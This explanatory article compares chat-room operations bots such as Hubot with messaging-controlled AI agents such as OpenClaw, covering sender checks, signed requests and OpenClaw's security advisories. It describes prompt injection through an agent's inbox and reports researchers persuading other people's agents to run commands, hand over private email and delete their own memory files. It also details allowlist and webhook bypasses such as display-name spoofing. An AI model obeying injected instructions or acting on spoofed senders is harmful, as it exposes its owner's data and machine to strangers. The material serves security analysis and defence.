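# What chat-driven operations bots show about the risks of AI agents controlled through messaging apps

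## How does a chat message become a command?

ChatOps is the practice of running technical operations by typing commands to a bot in a chat room shared with colleagues. It took shape around 2012 at GitHub, a company that hosts software code, where engineers deployed the website and checked on the servers from the chat room where they already talked. The bot, called an operations bot, compares messages with fixed command patterns and runs the script tied to the pattern that matches.

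Since late 2025, many people have given orders to AI agents in much the same way. A messaging-controlled agent takes orders through an app such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord and carries them out with tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands). The best known of these agents is OpenClaw, an open-source program that people run on their own machines. To the user, an agent and an operations bot look alike, because both make a remote machine act on a typed message. But an operations bot looks up the typed command, while an agent passes the message to a language model, which works out what to do.

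### ChatOps at GitHub

GitHub ran its bot, Hubot, privately for about a year before rewriting it and releasing it to the public in October 2011. By then, according to GitHub's *Say Hello to Hubot* (2011), the bot deployed the company's code, served as the interface to its automated tests and posted joke pictures. Chat-room bots date back to at least 1993, when Eggdrop was written for an older network, Internet Relay Chat (IRC). GitHub's contribution was to control its production servers through a bot and make that the normal way of working.

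A member of GitHub's operations team presented the practice as "ChatOps" at a conference in September 2012. In *Puppet at GitHub / ChatOps*, Newland (2012) explained that the aim was to make the infrastructure easier to operate through Hubot than through a terminal or a web browser. Opus Research (2015), citing a Wired article, also credits GitHub with the term.

Hubot's first version was only a wrapper around shell scripts that the team already used to manage and monitor its servers, so the bot did little that an engineer at a terminal could not. The benefit was that everyone in the chat room could see the work. A new employee saw from the first day how colleagues rolled out a change, what they checked afterwards and how they undid it. People stopped asking whether a deployment had finished or whether anyone was dealing with an alarm, because they could see the answer in the chat, which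 mattered to an operations team whose members all worked remotely. The team also didn't have to build phone support, because engineers could use a chat client on their phones. Newland pointed out that this let an engineer fix a server from a couch or a beach in Hawaii.

Later definitions still centered on the shared chat room. StackStorm makes an automation platform that works with Hubot. Its *What is ChatOps?* describes the practice as bringing background work into a common chat room, so that people can see discussion of what to do alongside the history of what was done.

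### Inside an operations bot

*ChatOps at GitHub* (Newland, 2013) walks through a change to the company's servers that includes the line `hubot deploy puppet to production`. Puppet is a program that configures servers to match a written description, which at GitHub ran to more than 100,000 lines. The command puts the latest version of this description on the central machine from which the other servers get their settings.

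An engineer types the line into Campfire, the chat service that GitHub used. Hubot is a member of the room, so Campfire delivers the line to it as to everyone else. The channel adapter, the code that connects a bot to one chat platform, handles the line first. Some adapters keep a connection open, while others listen at a webhook, a web address to which the platform pushes new messages. Either way, the adapter turns the platform's format into a plain message with a sender, a room and a text, so the rest of the bot can handle messages from Campfire and IRC in the same way.

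Hubot then checks the message against the text patterns in its scripts. Each script registers a pattern and a function to run when a message matches it, and a message that matches no pattern has no effect. GitHub let scripts use `hear` to check every message in the room or `respond` to check only messages addressed to the bot. A pattern can also allow part of the message to vary. In one of GitHub's own examples, whatever follows "hubot image me" becomes the search term for an image search. The deploy pattern must have allowed this too, since the 2012 slides use the same verb to send one branch of a different program to a single named server.

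When a message matches a script's pattern, the script runs. Some scripts do the whole job themselves. Leanpub's *Hubot Scripting* includes a script of a few lines that runs a fixed shell command to print the month's calendar, then posts the result. GitHub's deployments were bigger, so Hubot sent a structured request to an internal deployment service called heaven, which carried them out.

The bot holds the access needed to do all this. Under StackStorm's setup instructions, for example, it has two tokens that let it into Slack and a key to the automation system behind it. (A token is a secret string that gives whoever holds it the access of a bot, a user or a service.) The engineer who types a command needs none of these secrets, because the command runs with the bot's access. In 2013 any GitHub employee could run commands this way. A team that wants tighter control needs authentication,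 which establishes who sent a command, and authorization, which determines whether that person may run it.

Finally, the bot posts the output in the room. Newland's slide shows a short log of the Puppet deployment, in which it generates its environments, cleans up deleted branches, sends a restart command and lists the process that the restart affected. The next command was a dry run on one server, which showed that a package would have moved to a new version but left it unchanged. The commands after that made the real change and graphed the server's load. A person typed each command separately, after reading the result of the one before.

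Fixed patterns don't necessarily limit an operations bot to narrow powers. Its limits depend on how its scripts were written. StackStorm's worked example for adding a custom command is a pattern with two gaps, one for any shell command and one for the machines to run it on. A bot with only that pattern is a remote shell operated through chat.

### OpenClaw and its relatives

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first published what is now OpenClaw in November 2025. Steinberger wrote in the announcement of its present name that it started as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay". Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) report in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* that it was released as Clawdbot that November, renamed Moltbot in January 2026 and renamed OpenClaw on January 29. The name changed to Moltbot because Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, objected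 to the pun in "Clawdbot", and to OpenClaw because Steinberger never grew to like "Moltbot".

By the time of that announcement, the project had more than 100,000 stars on GitHub and had drawn two million visitors in a single week. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) reported over 330,000 stars in May 2026, and ClawBeat's *Hermes Went From 6K to 243K Github Stars* (2026) gives roughly 389,000 for September. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure attention better than use. Contributor numbers are perhaps more informative. Version 2.0, released on August 30, had 933 contributors, and OpenClaw estimates that it contains about half of all the code changes the project has ever merged. Between January 31 and April 15, security researchers and others filed 470 advisories against OpenClaw. An advisory is a published notice of a security flaw in software, usually with its fix.

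Other agents work similarly. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) names Hermes Agent, an open-source program from Nous Research that also combines lasting memory with messaging across several platforms. It had 243,000 stars in September, by ClawBeat's count. OpenAlternative's *ZeroClaw* describes a personal agent that runs on the owner's hardware and connects to more than 30 messaging channels. InfoQ also compares OpenClaw with ChatGPT Agent and Grok Bot, but these do browser and computer tasks on their vendors' machines. OpenClaw's owners run it themselves, so they take on more of the work of securing it.

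Messaging apps are no longer the only way to reach OpenClaw. In June, Hale (2026) reported on OpenClaw's own phone apps in *OpenClaw reveals iOS and Android mobile apps at last*. OpenClaw's makers now expect most people to first talk to the agent in a browser.

### Inside a messaging-controlled agent

One of the examples that OpenClaw's makers chose for version 2.0 shows how loosely an order can be worded. The owner (the person who set up the agent and on whose authority it acts) has received an iMessage from a brother asking which iPad the owner bought for their father. The owner tells the agent that the brother has just written and asks it to find the answer and send it to him, though nobody has written a pattern to match this request.

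The order arrives at a channel adapter, as it would with Hubot. In OpenClaw, as Suwansathit and colleagues describe it, the adapter checks the sender against an allowlist (the senders the owner accepts), works out which conversation the message belongs to, and hands it to the gateway. The gateway is an agent system's central process, which receives, checks and forwards messages. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, each machine runs one gateway, which holds all the agent's messaging connections. Phones and other computers can also connect to it and offer functions such as the camera, screen recording or the device's location.

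Before sending the order to the model, the program adds other text to it. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that precede the conversation, consists of a base text, background files and the agent's skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tell the model how to do one kind of task. Owners can write skills themselves or install other people's from a public registry. The rest of the added text comes from memory, which Wang and colleagues divide into a short-term kind that keeps recent conversation and a long-term store of the owner's preferences and past dealings. The program then sends all this text to a language model, which may be a commercial one such as Claude or GPT or one that runs on the owner's machine.

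The model can reply with text or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command, read a file, send a message or take another action. In the iPad example, the first call might search the owner's mail for the receipt. The program checks that the call is in the form the tool requires, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The model can then make another call, in this case to message the brother, and the cycle continues until it gives a final reply. If the model writes out a tool call as ordinary text, OpenClaw does not execute it, but may prompt the model to submit the call properly.

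Tools run on the host machine unless the owner configures a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running code, according to OpenClaw's introductory documentation of August 2026. Suwansathit and colleagues note that a command run on the host has full access to the machine's files and processes.

Some runs begin without an order. The makers' simplest example is an agent that watches an inbox for emails from the children's school and sends the owner a Telegram message when something important arrives. Strangers can also send text to that inbox, which makes prompt injection possible. In prompt injection, an AI model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

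### Workplace chat and consumer messaging apps

GitHub's engineers and a typical OpenClaw owner also use different kinds of chat platform. An employer administers workplace chat such as Slack or Microsoft Teams, and can create accounts and close them when people leave. Bots are added through the same kind of administration. StackStorm's users, for example, add Hubot through Slack's admin interface, where the bot receives its own tokens. Consumer messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram use personal accounts that have no administrator. OpenClaw reaches WhatsApp through Baileys, an open-source library that connects to an ordinary account much as WhatsApp's web client does.

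On either kind of platform, a bot can check the sender's stable identifier, which is an account number fixed by the platform, or their display name or username. A name can change, and someone else may be able to take it.

Office and home use overlap. OpenClaw also works in Slack and Teams, and version 2.0 added shared sessions in which several people can use one agent without losing its context. InfoQ quotes Steinberger as saying that the project's own developers have moved from separate coding tools to a shared agent that keeps track of what everyone is working on. This setup is similar to GitHub's old chat room.

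### One request through both systems

Suppose someone types "restart the web server" to Hubot in a company chat room or to OpenClaw over Telegram. Several questions need answers before the server restarts, and the two systems differ in who or what answers them.

| Question | Operations bot | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Is this sender acceptable? | Anyone in the room is, unless the team added a check | The channel adapter consults its allowlist |
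| What does the message ask for? | The pattern match settles it | The model interprets it |
| Which command, on which machine? | The script's author chose in advance, apart from any gaps the sender fills | The model chooses at that moment |
| May the command run? | Whatever check the script contains | Command policy and allowlist, plus a person if approval is on |
| What happens afterwards? | A person reads the output and types the next line | The model reads the output and may act again |

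The bot processes wording only by matching the message against set patterns, and it does this the same way every time. If the team wrote a pattern for "restart" and the sender types "bounce the web server", nothing happens. The script's author decided what "the web server" refers to weeks or years earlier, perhaps after a colleague had reviewed the script.

OpenClaw's model has to determine the command when the message arrives. It may find the name of the machine in memory or earlier in the conversation, or it may first run a harmless command to see which web server the host has. Then it writes the restart command itself. The owner can write "bounce" instead of "restart", or only complain that the site is slow, which the model may or may not treat as a request for a restart. People use such agents for this flexibility, but it also means that nobody can list in advance the commands a given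 message might produce.

OpenClaw has a formal check that resembles Hubot's pattern, but OpenClaw tests the tool call that the model produced, whereas Hubot tests what the person wrote. At this point OpenClaw tests only the call's form, so a well-formed command to restart the wrong server passes.

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a sandboxed agent's command runs on a real host only if the host's policy and allowlist permit it and, where the owner requires approval, a person approves it. An approval step is a pause in which a person or a second system must agree before an action runs. The documentation packaged with the software in May 2026 lists defaults that allow every command on the host and turn the approval prompt off, a combination OpenClaw's developers call "YOLO". An owner who kept those defaults had no approval step between the model's choice of command and the shell.

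After running the restart command, Hubot posts the output to the room and waits. If the server hasn't come back up, someone in the room has to notice and decide what to try. OpenClaw sends the output to the model first, and the model can open the log, change a line in a configuration file and restart the server again before the owner has read anything.

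## How did operations bots check who was giving an order?

At first, operations bots mostly didn't check who was giving an order. Hubot ran a command for anyone who typed it in a room that Hubot had joined, so the only check was the chat service's decision to let that person in. That suited GitHub, where every employee was allowed to run commands. Companies with stricter rules needed more checks, and over the following years developers added them inside individual scripts, then in front of all the scripts, and then in the systems that carried out the work.

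Most of what is known about these checks comes from documentation, source code and talks by the people who built them. These sources describe how a check was supposed to work, but they rarely give figures for the orders it refused or the accidents it prevented. They are better evidence of which gaps the designers knew about than of how much any one check helped.

### The room as the only check

In June 2014 a blog post, *Hubot security considerations*, listed what a newly installed Hubot would do for anyone in the chat room. `hubot DIE` shut the bot down, and `show storage` printed most of its memory, including any sensitive data that scripts had saved there. Hubot also came with two scripts for managing roles, which are labels that a script can require a person to have before running that person's command. If the installer had listed the bot's administrators in the `HUBOT_AUTH_ADMIN` setting,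 Hubot loaded the script that let only those people assign roles. Otherwise it loaded the other script, which let anyone in the room assign roles, including to themselves.

Hubot also listened for web requests. Teams mostly used this to let other services post notices in the chat, but a script could attach any function to a web address. According to the same post, these addresses were open by default. Hubot's documentation mentions only that a team can protect the listener with a username and password. The room check did not protect a function with an open address, because someone who had never been in the room could send the request.

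Checking who gave an order mattered because the bot ran commands with its own access. In *How to securely scale ChatOps in the enterprise*, Vijayan quotes Asaf Yigal of the log-management company Logz.io as saying that a ChatOps script can reach any data its author can reach. Anyone who could trigger the script could therefore reach that data too.

### Roles inside each script

The stricter of the two role scripts was *auth.coffee*. An administrator gave someone a role by typing a sentence such as "hubot alice has deploy role". The role had no effect until whoever wrote the deploy command added a call to `hasRole`, which looked up the sender's roles and returned true or false. They also had to write what the bot should do in each case. *Getting authentication with hubot using auth.coffee* demonstrates this with Hubot's test command, "ping", to which the bot normally replies "PONG". After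 the edit, the bot replies "PONG" to people with the ping role and tells everyone else that they can't ask for it.

The script included two sensible precautions. Nobody could become an administrator through the chat, because that role came only from a setting on the bot's server. The script also recognized people by their stable identifiers instead of their names, which its developers considered insecure. This became more important in 2017, when Slack moved to display names, warned developers that a channel shared between workspaces could contain several users with the same name, and told them to identify people by user ID (Slack, 2017).

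This approach was weak because every command needed its own check. To restrict a script that someone else had written, a team had to copy it, add the call to `hasRole` and maintain the copy as the original changed. The ping tutorial called this "disappointing" but offered no better way. If a team installed a script without adding the check, anyone in the chat room could use it.

### Checks in front of every script

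Hubot 2.14.0 solved this problem by adding middleware, which is code that runs after a message has matched a pattern but before the script does anything. A single piece of middleware can check every command.

Engineers at Box, which sells online file storage to companies, had built such a layer. Many enterprise software companies protected restricted systems by letting operators, but not developers, touch production. A bot that obeyed anyone in the chat room would have broken that rule. Box's *Securing ChatOps to Enable DevOps* explains that the engineers first made it possible to add middleware to Hubot, then wrote security checks that used it. Developers could then make production changes from chat while Box still met its internal and external security requirements. This is the builders' own account and describes the aim more than the results. *ChatOps* (Kidd, 2015) records a conference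 discussion in Washington in June 2015, where the work of Box's Michael Ansel was the example recommended to people who wanted approvals in chat.

With middleware, each team had to choose its own defaults, and Hubot's *Patterns* describes the options. A team can list the people allowed to use powerful commands, but then a new employee can't use them until someone updates the list. Listing only the people who aren't allowed takes less work but gives every new employee full access. The team also has to decide whether new commands are restricted or open by default. The guide calls scripts from outside the company particularly risky when commands are open by default.

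The guide's sample code lists the powerful commands and the people allowed to run them, and lets anyone run the rest. A comment describes the entry in the list of people as a user ID, but the code compares it with the sender's name, which *auth.coffee* had stopped relying on.

Middleware still depended on script authors, because it recognizes a command by an identifier that the author has to supply. According to the guide, most scripts didn't have one. An add-on called *hubot-auth-middleware-ext* reads the roles and rooms a command requires from settings attached to that command. Without these settings, it lets the command through and logs that it did so "without auth checks". A team can change this so that the bot ignores such commands.

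Recent versions of Hubot have a similar default. A command's author can list the roles it requires, but Hubot ignores the list unless the team also supplies code that looks up people's roles. Hubot always enforces limits on which room a command may come from. More than a decade after the first Hubot, restricting commands by room still takes the least work to set up.

#### PoshBot and Gort

Other bots had access control from the start or close to it. PoshBot is a bot written in PowerShell, Microsoft's scripting language. Its *Command Authorization* describes a model of permissions, roles and groups. A plugin's author defines permissions such as "Read" and "Write" for the plugin (a package of commands) and attaches them to individual commands. The bot's administrator then combines permissions from several plugins into roles, such as one for the service desk, and people receive those roles through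 groups.

This is an improvement on *auth.coffee* because PoshBot itself performs the check, so a command's author only has to name the required permission. If the author names none, anyone can run the command. The developers intended this, as PoshBot's release notes list a fix for a bug that stopped people without any permissions from running commands that required none. From version 0.11.0, administrators could also add their own central checks, according to PoshBot's *Middleware Hooks*.

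Gort, another chat bot, gives the operator more control. According to Gort's *Permissions and Rules* guide, the author of a set of commands can suggest rules, but the operator can replace them. A rule can also depend on what the sender typed after the command's name. In the guide's example, one permission lets a person switch off most sets of commands, but switching off the set called "prod" requires a second permission. Gort also keeps its own user accounts and links each person's chat names to their account, so someone who uses two chat services has the same permissions in both.

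#### The gap in StackStorm

StackStorm had a role system by 2016, but it did not cover commands sent from chat. JJediny (2016), in *RBAC for ChatOps in StackStorm*, asked the developers how to give operations staff full use of the bot while others in the channel could only read information. A developer who posts as emedvedev replied that there was no official way to do this, though users often asked for it. One reason was the amount of work needed to match each chat user to a StackStorm user, set permissions for each chat command and decide what the bot's own account could do. The other was commercial, since the role system was part of the paid edition.

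Middleware written for Hubot didn't solve the problem either. Another user in the same discussion found that StackStorm sent all its chat commands through one very broad Hubot pattern, so the middleware treated them all as one command and could not restrict them individually. This user rewrote StackStorm's plugin to register each command separately.

An engineer described the effect in 2018. Customer support staff needed to run a few diagnostic tasks on servers at clients' sites, while the engineer's own team wanted to be able to run anything. StackStorm could not tell the two groups apart in chat, so the engineer removed every chat command that the support staff didn't need, which meant the engineer's team couldn't use those commands either. StackStorm has since published the code of its role system, according to StackStorm's *Role Based Access Control*.

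### Leaving the decision to the back-end system

A different approach was to check permissions outside the bot. A TechBeacon article from around 2018 recommended that companies build their automation outside the chat and have the chat tool pass along the identity of whoever typed the command. The automation then decides whether to carry it out, so the same rules can apply to orders from chat, a terminal or a web page. The article also pointed out that an auditor may ask who can shut down an important system, and a company would have a poor answer if anyone in the chat room could.

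In an interview with Vijayan, Jason Hand of VictorOps, which made incident-handling software, advised companies to connect the bot to their staff directory so that it could check each command against the sender's entry. Hand said that many organizations thought the chat log gave them enough accountability, but that a log can't prevent a mistake. Dmitri Zimine, whose team worked on StackStorm, told Vijayan that the difficulty of connecting a directory depended on the chat service. HipChat, a rival of Slack at the time, connected easily to Microsoft's directory software, while Slack could require a custom table matching its users to the company's.

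StackStorm's *Action Aliases* shows how a bot can pass along the identity of the person giving an order. Each order from chat reaches StackStorm with two user names and a channel. The field `api_user` contains the person who typed the command, and `user` contains the StackStorm account that the bot uses. A workflow that checked only `user` would get the same account no matter who typed the command.

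Under this arrangement, the back-end system relies on the bot for the sender's name. If anything other than the bot can send a request and fill in that name, it can bypass the permissions. GitHub designed a protocol to address this problem.

### GitHub's Chatops RPC

RPC stands for "remote procedure call", in which one program calls a function in another. According to GitHub's *Why Chatops RPC?*, the earlier bridge from Hubot to shell scripts did a poor job of limiting each script to the tokens it needed. Chatops RPC moved the code for each command to the server that does the work and left Hubot to pass messages. Lavender's *chatops-controller* (2017) is the server's half of the system, and *hubot-chatops-rpc* (2017) is the half that runs in Hubot.

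#### From the chat room to the server

The documentation of *hubot-chatops-rpc* follows one command from start to finish:

1. A deployment server publishes a list of its commands, with a text pattern for each. Hubot fetches the list every ten seconds.
2. A user called bhuga, in a room called developer-experience, types `.deploy options hubot` to ask where the program "hubot" can be deployed.
3. The text matches a pattern, so Hubot writes a request: `{"user":"bhuga","method":"wcid","params":{"app":"hubot"},"room_id":"developer-experience"}`.
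4. Hubot signs the request and sends it to the server.
5. The server checks the signature, decides whether bhuga may run this command, runs it and returns a line of text, which Hubot posts in the room.

#### The signature

Hubot adds three things to each request. The first is a nonce, a random string that it uses only once. The others are the current time and the signature. To make the signature, Hubot joins the parts of the request into one string:

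`URL + newline + nonce + newline + timestamp + newline + body`

The body is the text in step 3, so the signature covers the user's name, the room and everything the user typed. (One of the documentation's examples has a full stop between the nonce and the timestamp, but the written rule calls for a newline. If the two sides followed different versions, every signature would fail.)

Hubot signs the string with RS256, a standard method that combines the SHA-256 hash function with RSA encryption. SHA-256 reduces the string to a 256-bit number, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Hubot pads that number to a fixed format to get a larger number, *m*, and calculates the signature *s*:

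`s = m^d mod n`

Here *d* is Hubot's private key. The server has the matching public key, which consists of *n* and another number, *e*. It builds the string from the request it received, calculates its own *m*, and checks that

`s^e mod n = m`

If someone changed "bhuga" to another name on the way, the server's *m* would be different and the check would fail. Nobody can feasibly work out *d* from the public key, which is 4,096 bits long in the setup instructions.

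GitHub's earlier version instead used a secret token shared by Hubot and all the servers, and any request that included it was valid. This kept strangers out, but any server could pose as Hubot. The deployment server, for example, could have sent another server an order in any employee's name. With a key pair, a server can check Hubot's signature but cannot produce one. Each server can also accept a second public key, which helps when a team replaces the first.

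The signed string also includes the URL, which ties a request to one server. *chatops-controller* requires the team to put the server's address in its settings, because Rails, the web framework it runs on, would otherwise use whatever host name the incoming request contained.

#### Rejecting a replay

A signature alone doesn't stop a replay, in which someone records a valid request and sends it again. The copy is identical to the original, so its signature is still valid. If the original ordered a server restart, the server would restart twice.

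The nonce lets a server recognize the copy, because the server can store each nonce it receives and refuse any request that reuses one. The person who recorded the request can't swap in a fresh nonce, because the nonce is part of the signed string. Hubot also signs the timestamp, so the server can refuse old requests. This keeps the list of nonces short, because a server that refuses anything older than five minutes can delete a nonce once its request is too old to be accepted.

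The protocol leaves much of this to whoever writes the server. Its documentation says that servers "can" remember nonces but doesn't require them to, and it sets no maximum age for a request, so a server could follow the protocol, verify every signature and still run the same order twice.

#### What the server trusts

Servers should assume that the sender controls everything in `params`, but they should trust `user` and `room_id`. In the example, bhuga typed the "hubot" in `params` and could have typed anything, so the server has to check that it is the name of a real program before using it. A sender can even add arguments that the command's author never listed, because Hubot forwards any text in the form `--reason` followed by a value. Hubot supplied the name "bhuga", however, after the chat service identified the account that posted the message.

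StackStorm's designers had the same concern about typed values. Its users can also add parameters to a command, so the command's author can mark some parameters as immutable. A message that tries to change one produces an error.

The rule makes Hubot responsible for identifying every user. The server decides what bhuga may do, but it can't check whether bhuga's account sent the message. If Hubot matched a chat account to the wrong GitHub login, or if someone obtained Hubot's private key, the server would receive a properly signed order under the wrong name. According to the protocol's documentation, the server has to rely on the name it receives. A server may require a second proof of identity from the person before it acts, but the protocol doesn't define how.

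### Platform, account and person

Suppose an order to deploy arrives in Alice's name. The bot's operators might want to know whether the request came from the chat platform (or from the bot, if a back-end server received it), whether the command was sent from Alice's account, and whether Alice herself was using the account. These questions require different checks.

| Check | Did the platform or bot send this? | Did Alice's account type it? | Is Alice at the keyboard? |
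|---|---|---|---|
| Webhook signature | Yes | Only if the platform reports the account correctly | Not checked |
| Chatops RPC signature | Yes, the bot did | Only if the bot reports the account correctly | Not checked |
| Role check | Not checked | Takes the reported account as given, then decides what it may do | Not checked |
| Second factor for the command | Not checked | Not checked | Someone with Alice's phone agreed |
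| Message signed on Alice's device | Not checked | Someone with Alice's signing key wrote it | Only if signing requires Alice to be there |

#### Webhook signatures

Anyone who finds the address of a bot's webhook can send requests to it, so platforms sign the requests they send. Slack signs with a secret it shares with the bot's developer and includes a timestamp in the signature. Its sample code rejects a request whose timestamp differs from the bot's clock by more than five minutes. Sharing a secret is safer here than it was at GitHub, because only two parties have it and neither can use it to deceive a third. Some bots still use an older method, in which the developer checks each request for a fixed token. In *Slack Apps*, dd32 asked for WordPress.org's Slack programs to switch from tokens to signatures, as a low-priority task.

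Lacy, an architect at Cisco, wrote a tutorial for the company's Webex chat service in which the bot makes two separate checks. It first checks the request's signature to confirm that Webex sent it. It then looks for the sender's email address in a list of approved users, because Webex will deliver a message from anybody who can mention the bot in a room. The tutorial also shows how easily a handwritten check can go wrong. The first version of its code answers a badly signed request with "Access denied" but then passes the request to the next step anyway. A later listing adds the missing instruction to stop.

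#### A second factor

Neither signature would show that someone else was using Alice's account. To guard against that, some teams added a second factor, a further proof of identity. Teams can require it at login, and Jen Andre, who ran the security automation company Komand, advised Vijayan's readers to choose a chat platform that supports this. A check at login makes a stolen password less useful, but it doesn't establish who types a command later in the day.

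Other teams required a second factor for particular commands. Hand's June 2015 slides, *(Secure) Real World ChatOps*, give the example of a bot that refuses to upgrade a customer's account until the employee responds to a notification on their phone. Netflix built this kind of check into HubCommander, a Slack bot for managing its code repositories. According to HubCommander's *Authentication Plugins*, the bot can use Duo, a commercial login service, to ask for approval on the user's device before it runs a command. An administrator has to turn this feature on for each command.

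The prompt also has to reach the right phone. The sample script in *hubot-duo* sends it to the Duo user whose name matches the sender's chat name. This works only if each person has the same name in both systems and nobody can take someone else's.

StackStorm had an experimental feature that also used Duo. Emedvedev, one of its developers, called it "launch confirmation rather than 2FA" because StackStorm had not established who the sender was before it asked for the second proof, so there was no first factor. Emedvedev suggested that a team could use the feature in place of access control by having the prompt go to a few trusted people. The prompt would then work as a colleague's approval and would not identify the sender.

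#### Signed messages

Hand's slides also include a sample conversation in which an employee asks the bot to change the structure of a production database. The bot refuses because the order came from an ordinary chat program, and it tells the employee to use a special one that signs messages. When the order arrives again with a valid signature, the bot carries it out. The slides don't describe a company that worked this way.

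If senders signed orders on their own devices, the bot would not have to rely on the chat platform to identify them. Someone who could post as Alice but lacked her key could not give the bot an order, and neither could an intruder inside the platform. But the key would be on Alice's laptop, so anyone who used the laptop while it was unlocked could also sign an order, unless the signing program asked for a password or fingerprint each time.

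## How do messaging-controlled agents check it, and where have the checks failed?

OpenClaw checks who sent a message before the model sees it. Its default settings are stricter than Hubot's were, because a stranger who writes to the agent directly can't reach the model until the owner approves them. But once OpenClaw has accepted someone, few rules limit what that person can order, so the model mostly decides which orders to carry out. Both the sender checks and the model's decisions have failed. In early 2026, security researchers reported dozens of flaws in how OpenClaw handled incoming messages. In February, a group of AI researchers persuaded OpenClaw agents they didn't own to run commands, hand over private email and delete the agents' own memory files.

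### Pairing codes and allowlists

Most channels use pairing by default for direct messages. According to OpenClaw's *Security and access control*, when an unknown sender messages the agent, OpenClaw replies with a code and doesn't process the message. The owner approves the sender by entering the code in a command such as `openclaw pairing approve whatsapp`. The codes expire, and each channel can hold only three pending requests.

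If a friend reads the code out over the phone, the owner knows that the friend controls the account that made the request. But the owner can also approve a request from the pending list without speaking to anybody, in which case the code proves very little.

An owner who doesn't want pairing can write an allowlist in advance. To open the agent to everyone, the owner must both set the policy to "open" and put a wildcard in the allowlist. On WhatsApp, the setup program asks for the owner's phone number and adds it to the list. If the owner never sets up a list, only the owner's number can send the agent direct messages, according to OpenClaw's published security program. A few workplace channels have looser defaults. ClickClack, for example, accepts every member of the workspace, much as Hubot accepted everyone in the room.

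Group messages need separate rules because a group can include people the owner has never approved. The owner lists the rooms where the agent may take part. The owner can also limit the agent to messages that mention it, or to messages from listed people. OpenClaw recommends one of these extra limits for rooms with broad or public membership. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which only people on an allowlist can address OpenClaw in a group.

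The same paper warns that these lists are hard to manage. OpenClaw has separate policies for the whole installation, each agent, each session and each tool, and complicated rules for which one takes precedence. An owner can therefore write a valid policy that lets in the wrong people, and an audit tool may miss the error because it can't compare the policy with what the owner intended.

### The 470 advisories

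Suwansathit and colleagues at Texas A&M University studied the 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw by mid-April. They sorted them by the component that contained the flaw and the stage of an attack at which someone could use it, and for some flaws they also compared the code before and after the fix. The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by February 16, researchers added 150 by the end of that month, and the other 247 came in March and the first half of April.

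| Part of OpenClaw | February count | Mid-April count | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
| Incoming messages | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command filter | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools such as the browser and file access | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text reaching the model | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host machine, model provider, other agents | 0 | 6 | 1.3% |
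| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

The 119 advisories on incoming messages cover allowlists, webhooks and the code that assigns each message to a conversation. OpenClaw had adapters for 15 messaging platforms, and each adapter did its own checking, so the developers could make the same mistake separately in each one.

These counts partly reflect close scrutiny, because OpenClaw had quickly become very popular and attracted researchers. An advisory also records a flaw whether or not anyone exploited it, and many of these flaws affected only owners who had installed a particular plugin.

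The study examines 35 of the incoming-message advisories closely, the same number as in its February count. Thirteen are allowlist failures, ten are failures to check webhook requests, and twelve are cases where an adapter leaked credentials or let someone insert text into what the model reads. The study doesn't break down the other 84, so these proportions may not hold for all 119.

#### The display-name error

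Most of the 13 allowlist failures come from one mistake. The adapter compared the allowlist with a name that the sender could change.

Nextcloud Talk, a chat service that organizations host themselves, gives each user a permanent ID and a display name. Suppose an owner puts "alice" on the allowlist, meaning the user whose ID is alice. OpenClaw's adapter checked the ID first and, if that didn't match, the display name:

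`before the fix: accept if ID is on the list, or name is on the list`

`after the fix: accept if ID is on the list`

Before the fix, any other user of that Nextcloud server could give the agent orders by changing their display name to "alice", which takes no special privileges. The code labeled each match as "id" or "name", so the developers had evidently meant to accept names, probably for convenience.

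Telegram accounts have a permanent number and, if the user wants one, a username such as @alice. OpenClaw accepted either to identify a user. If Alice gave up her username, whoever registered it next would also get her access to the agent. OpenClaw's automated tests didn't catch this because one of them had been written to confirm that usernames worked. When the developers fixed the flaw, they changed that test to confirm that usernames were rejected.

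Hubot's *auth.coffee* avoided this mistake years earlier by using stable identifiers. But OpenClaw left the choice of identifier to whoever wrote each adapter, and several made the same mistake. Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a single shared function that picks the identifier for every platform, and argue that it would have prevented all 13 failures.

That may be too optimistic. The 13 counted advisories include one for iMessage, and GitLab's collection of OpenClaw advisories includes an iMessage allowlist flaw with a different cause. That flaw let people whom the owner had paired for direct messages give orders in groups without being on the group's list. If this is the same advisory, a shared function for choosing identifiers wouldn't have helped, because OpenClaw had identified the person correctly and then applied the wrong list.

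The versions named in GitLab's collection date from February 2026 or earlier. The collection includes another clear case of the display-name error, in the Google Chat adapter, which matched people by email address as well as by permanent ID. It also includes more cases where OpenClaw applied the wrong rule. The documentation described the optional Twitch plugin's allowlist as a firm limit, but unless the owner also restricted access by role, the plugin let in anyone who could mention the bot. On Slack, an owner who opened direct messages to everyone also let everyone run privileged commands, because the code treated permission to talk to the agent as permission to control it.

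#### Requests the platform never sent

A stable identifier is useful only if it came from the platform. In the ten webhook failures, OpenClaw accepted requests without properly checking who had sent them.

Telegram can deliver messages to a webhook along with a secret that shows they are genuine. According to GitLab, OpenClaw didn't check for the secret if the owner hadn't set one. Anyone who could reach the webhook could then send it a fake message with the owner's account number as the sender, and the message would pass the allowlist. This affected only owners who had turned on Telegram webhooks, which are off by default.

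The OpenClaw plugin for BlueBubbles, a program that connects other software to iMessage, had a less obvious version of the problem. It accepted any request from the same machine without checking the password. Many people run a proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it on, on that machine. Every request that came through the proxy looked local, so the plugin accepted outside requests without the password too.

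OpenClaw's adapter for Twilio, a telephone and messaging service, had an option that skipped the signature check in some setups. OpenClaw's documentation called this option "less secure", which Suwansathit and colleagues think understated the problem. Owners could easily have taken the option as a reasonable trade-off without realizing that it removed the check.

#### Why the fixes removed code

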